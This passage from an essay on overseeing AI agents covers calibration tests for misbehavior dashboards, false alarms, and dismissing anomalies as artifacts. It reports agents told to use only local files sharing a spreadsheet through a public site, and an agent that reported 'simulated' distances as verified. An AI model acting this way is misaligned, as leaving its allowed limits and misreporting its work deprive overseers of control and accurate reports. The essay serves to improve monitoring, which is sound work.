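A dashboard team could apply the test to a rate. Suppose the dashboard estimates each week what share of runs contain misbehavior, with a standard error of one percentage point. People independently relabel a random sample and make their own estimate, with a standard error of two points. If both standard errors are right, the variance of the gap between the estimates is 1² + 2² = 5. The squared gap divided by 5 should then average about 1, and over ten weeks the average should stay between 0.32 and 2.05. If the squared gaps average 15, the result is 3, so at least one of the standard errors is too small.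 The dashboard's is more likely to be too small if it was calculated without accounting for the judge's mistakes.

The test is unreliable if someone removes the largest misses first. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual interpretation of d² is wrong for detections that have already passed a gate, which discards those with d² above a cutoff. If a tracker on a flat map has a true error variance twice its stated error variance, its d² should average 4. With a gate at 4, the remaining detections average only 1.67, below the 2 expected without a gate if the stated variance were correct, so a badly overconfident tracker looks slightly too cautious. A dashboard team would make the same mistake if it discarded weeks with unusually large gaps as outliers.

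Passing the test also doesn't prove that the estimates are right, because it compares predictions with measurements, not with the truth. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a simulated drone tracker with an average of 0.55 where 3 was expected, which makes the tracker look very cautious. But it was overconfident when checked against the drones' true positions, because its two-dimensional model could not represent everything that affected the measurements. Agent monitoring can have the same problem. If the dashboard and the human readers both rely on a log that omits scripts, their estimates may agree closely and both be too low.

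### Do the checks create more noise than they remove?

Every check can raise false alarms. If a team adds ten independent checks and each one wrongly fails 1% of sound runs, about 956 of 10,000 sound runs will fail at least one. An overseer who already ignores half the alerts won't benefit from the extra alerts.

Transect's warnings show how this can happen. A "verifier" model rechecks some of the labels, and if it changes even one, the report displays a red warning. By default, a run with 129 phases would get about six of these checks. If the verifier changed 5% of the labels it checked, about a quarter of such runs would get a red warning. Pilditch and colleagues note that a changed label doesn't prove the original was wrong.

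Most failed checks should not trigger alerts. When a count doesn't balance, the dashboard can mark the affected run "incomplete" without sending an alert. If the tracing service fails and breaks 500 runs, the overseer should get one message about the service rather than 500 about agents. Scripted runs and relabeling can follow a schedule, so they don't interrupt anyone watching a live agent.

Some checks save more work than they create. Suppose a full investigation of an anomaly takes two hours and looking it up in an independent record takes five minutes. Investigating all 100 anomalies in the earlier example would take 200 hours. Looking them all up first and investigating only the 23 confirmed ones would take about 54, but would miss the one real case among the 77 that the independent record didn't confirm.

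### "Artifact" as an excuse

That one missed case is the more serious objection. People who have learned how often dashboards err can blame the logging for anything they would rather not investigate, and doing so is less disruptive than stopping an agent.

A technical fault and real misbehavior can also occur together. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026, in which several agents building a spreadsheet were instructed to use only local files. A technical fault kept the agents from opening one another's files, and they exchanged the spreadsheet on a public file-sharing site instead. An overseer who investigated the upload and found the fault might have closed the case as a technical problem, even though the agents really did send the file outside.

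AI agents often disregard warning signs. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model read 95 failed runs in full. In 68 of them, evidence of the agents' mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify distances to gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. No human checked the model's labels, and they describe how agents handle evidence, not how overseers do. But the Anthropic incidents suggest that people can also overlook evidence in stored transcripts for months.

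An anomaly should count as an artifact only when someone has found the faulty step, and ideally reproduced it. If the dashboard lists the payroll read under B, finding A's process number on the original record would be enough evidence, but knowing that the matching is sometimes wrong would not. Until someone finds such evidence, the case should stay open as "unresolved".

An event's absence from the second record is good evidence that it didn't happen only if that record would normally contain it. Suppose the second recorder captures half of real events instead of 95%. Of the 100 anomalies, 76 artifacts and ten real events would be unconfirmed, so about 12% of the unconfirmed anomalies would be real. Dismissing them all would discard half of the real misbehavior.

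Teams can also audit their dismissals. In the original example, one in 77 unconfirmed cases is real, so a team that fully investigated 100 randomly chosen dismissals would have about a 73% chance of finding at least one mistake. An overseer can also act before knowing the cause of an alarm. If B seems about to publish salary data, the overseer can hold the post while someone checks which agent opened the file. If the alarm turns out to be an artifact, the only harm is that a status note goes out late.
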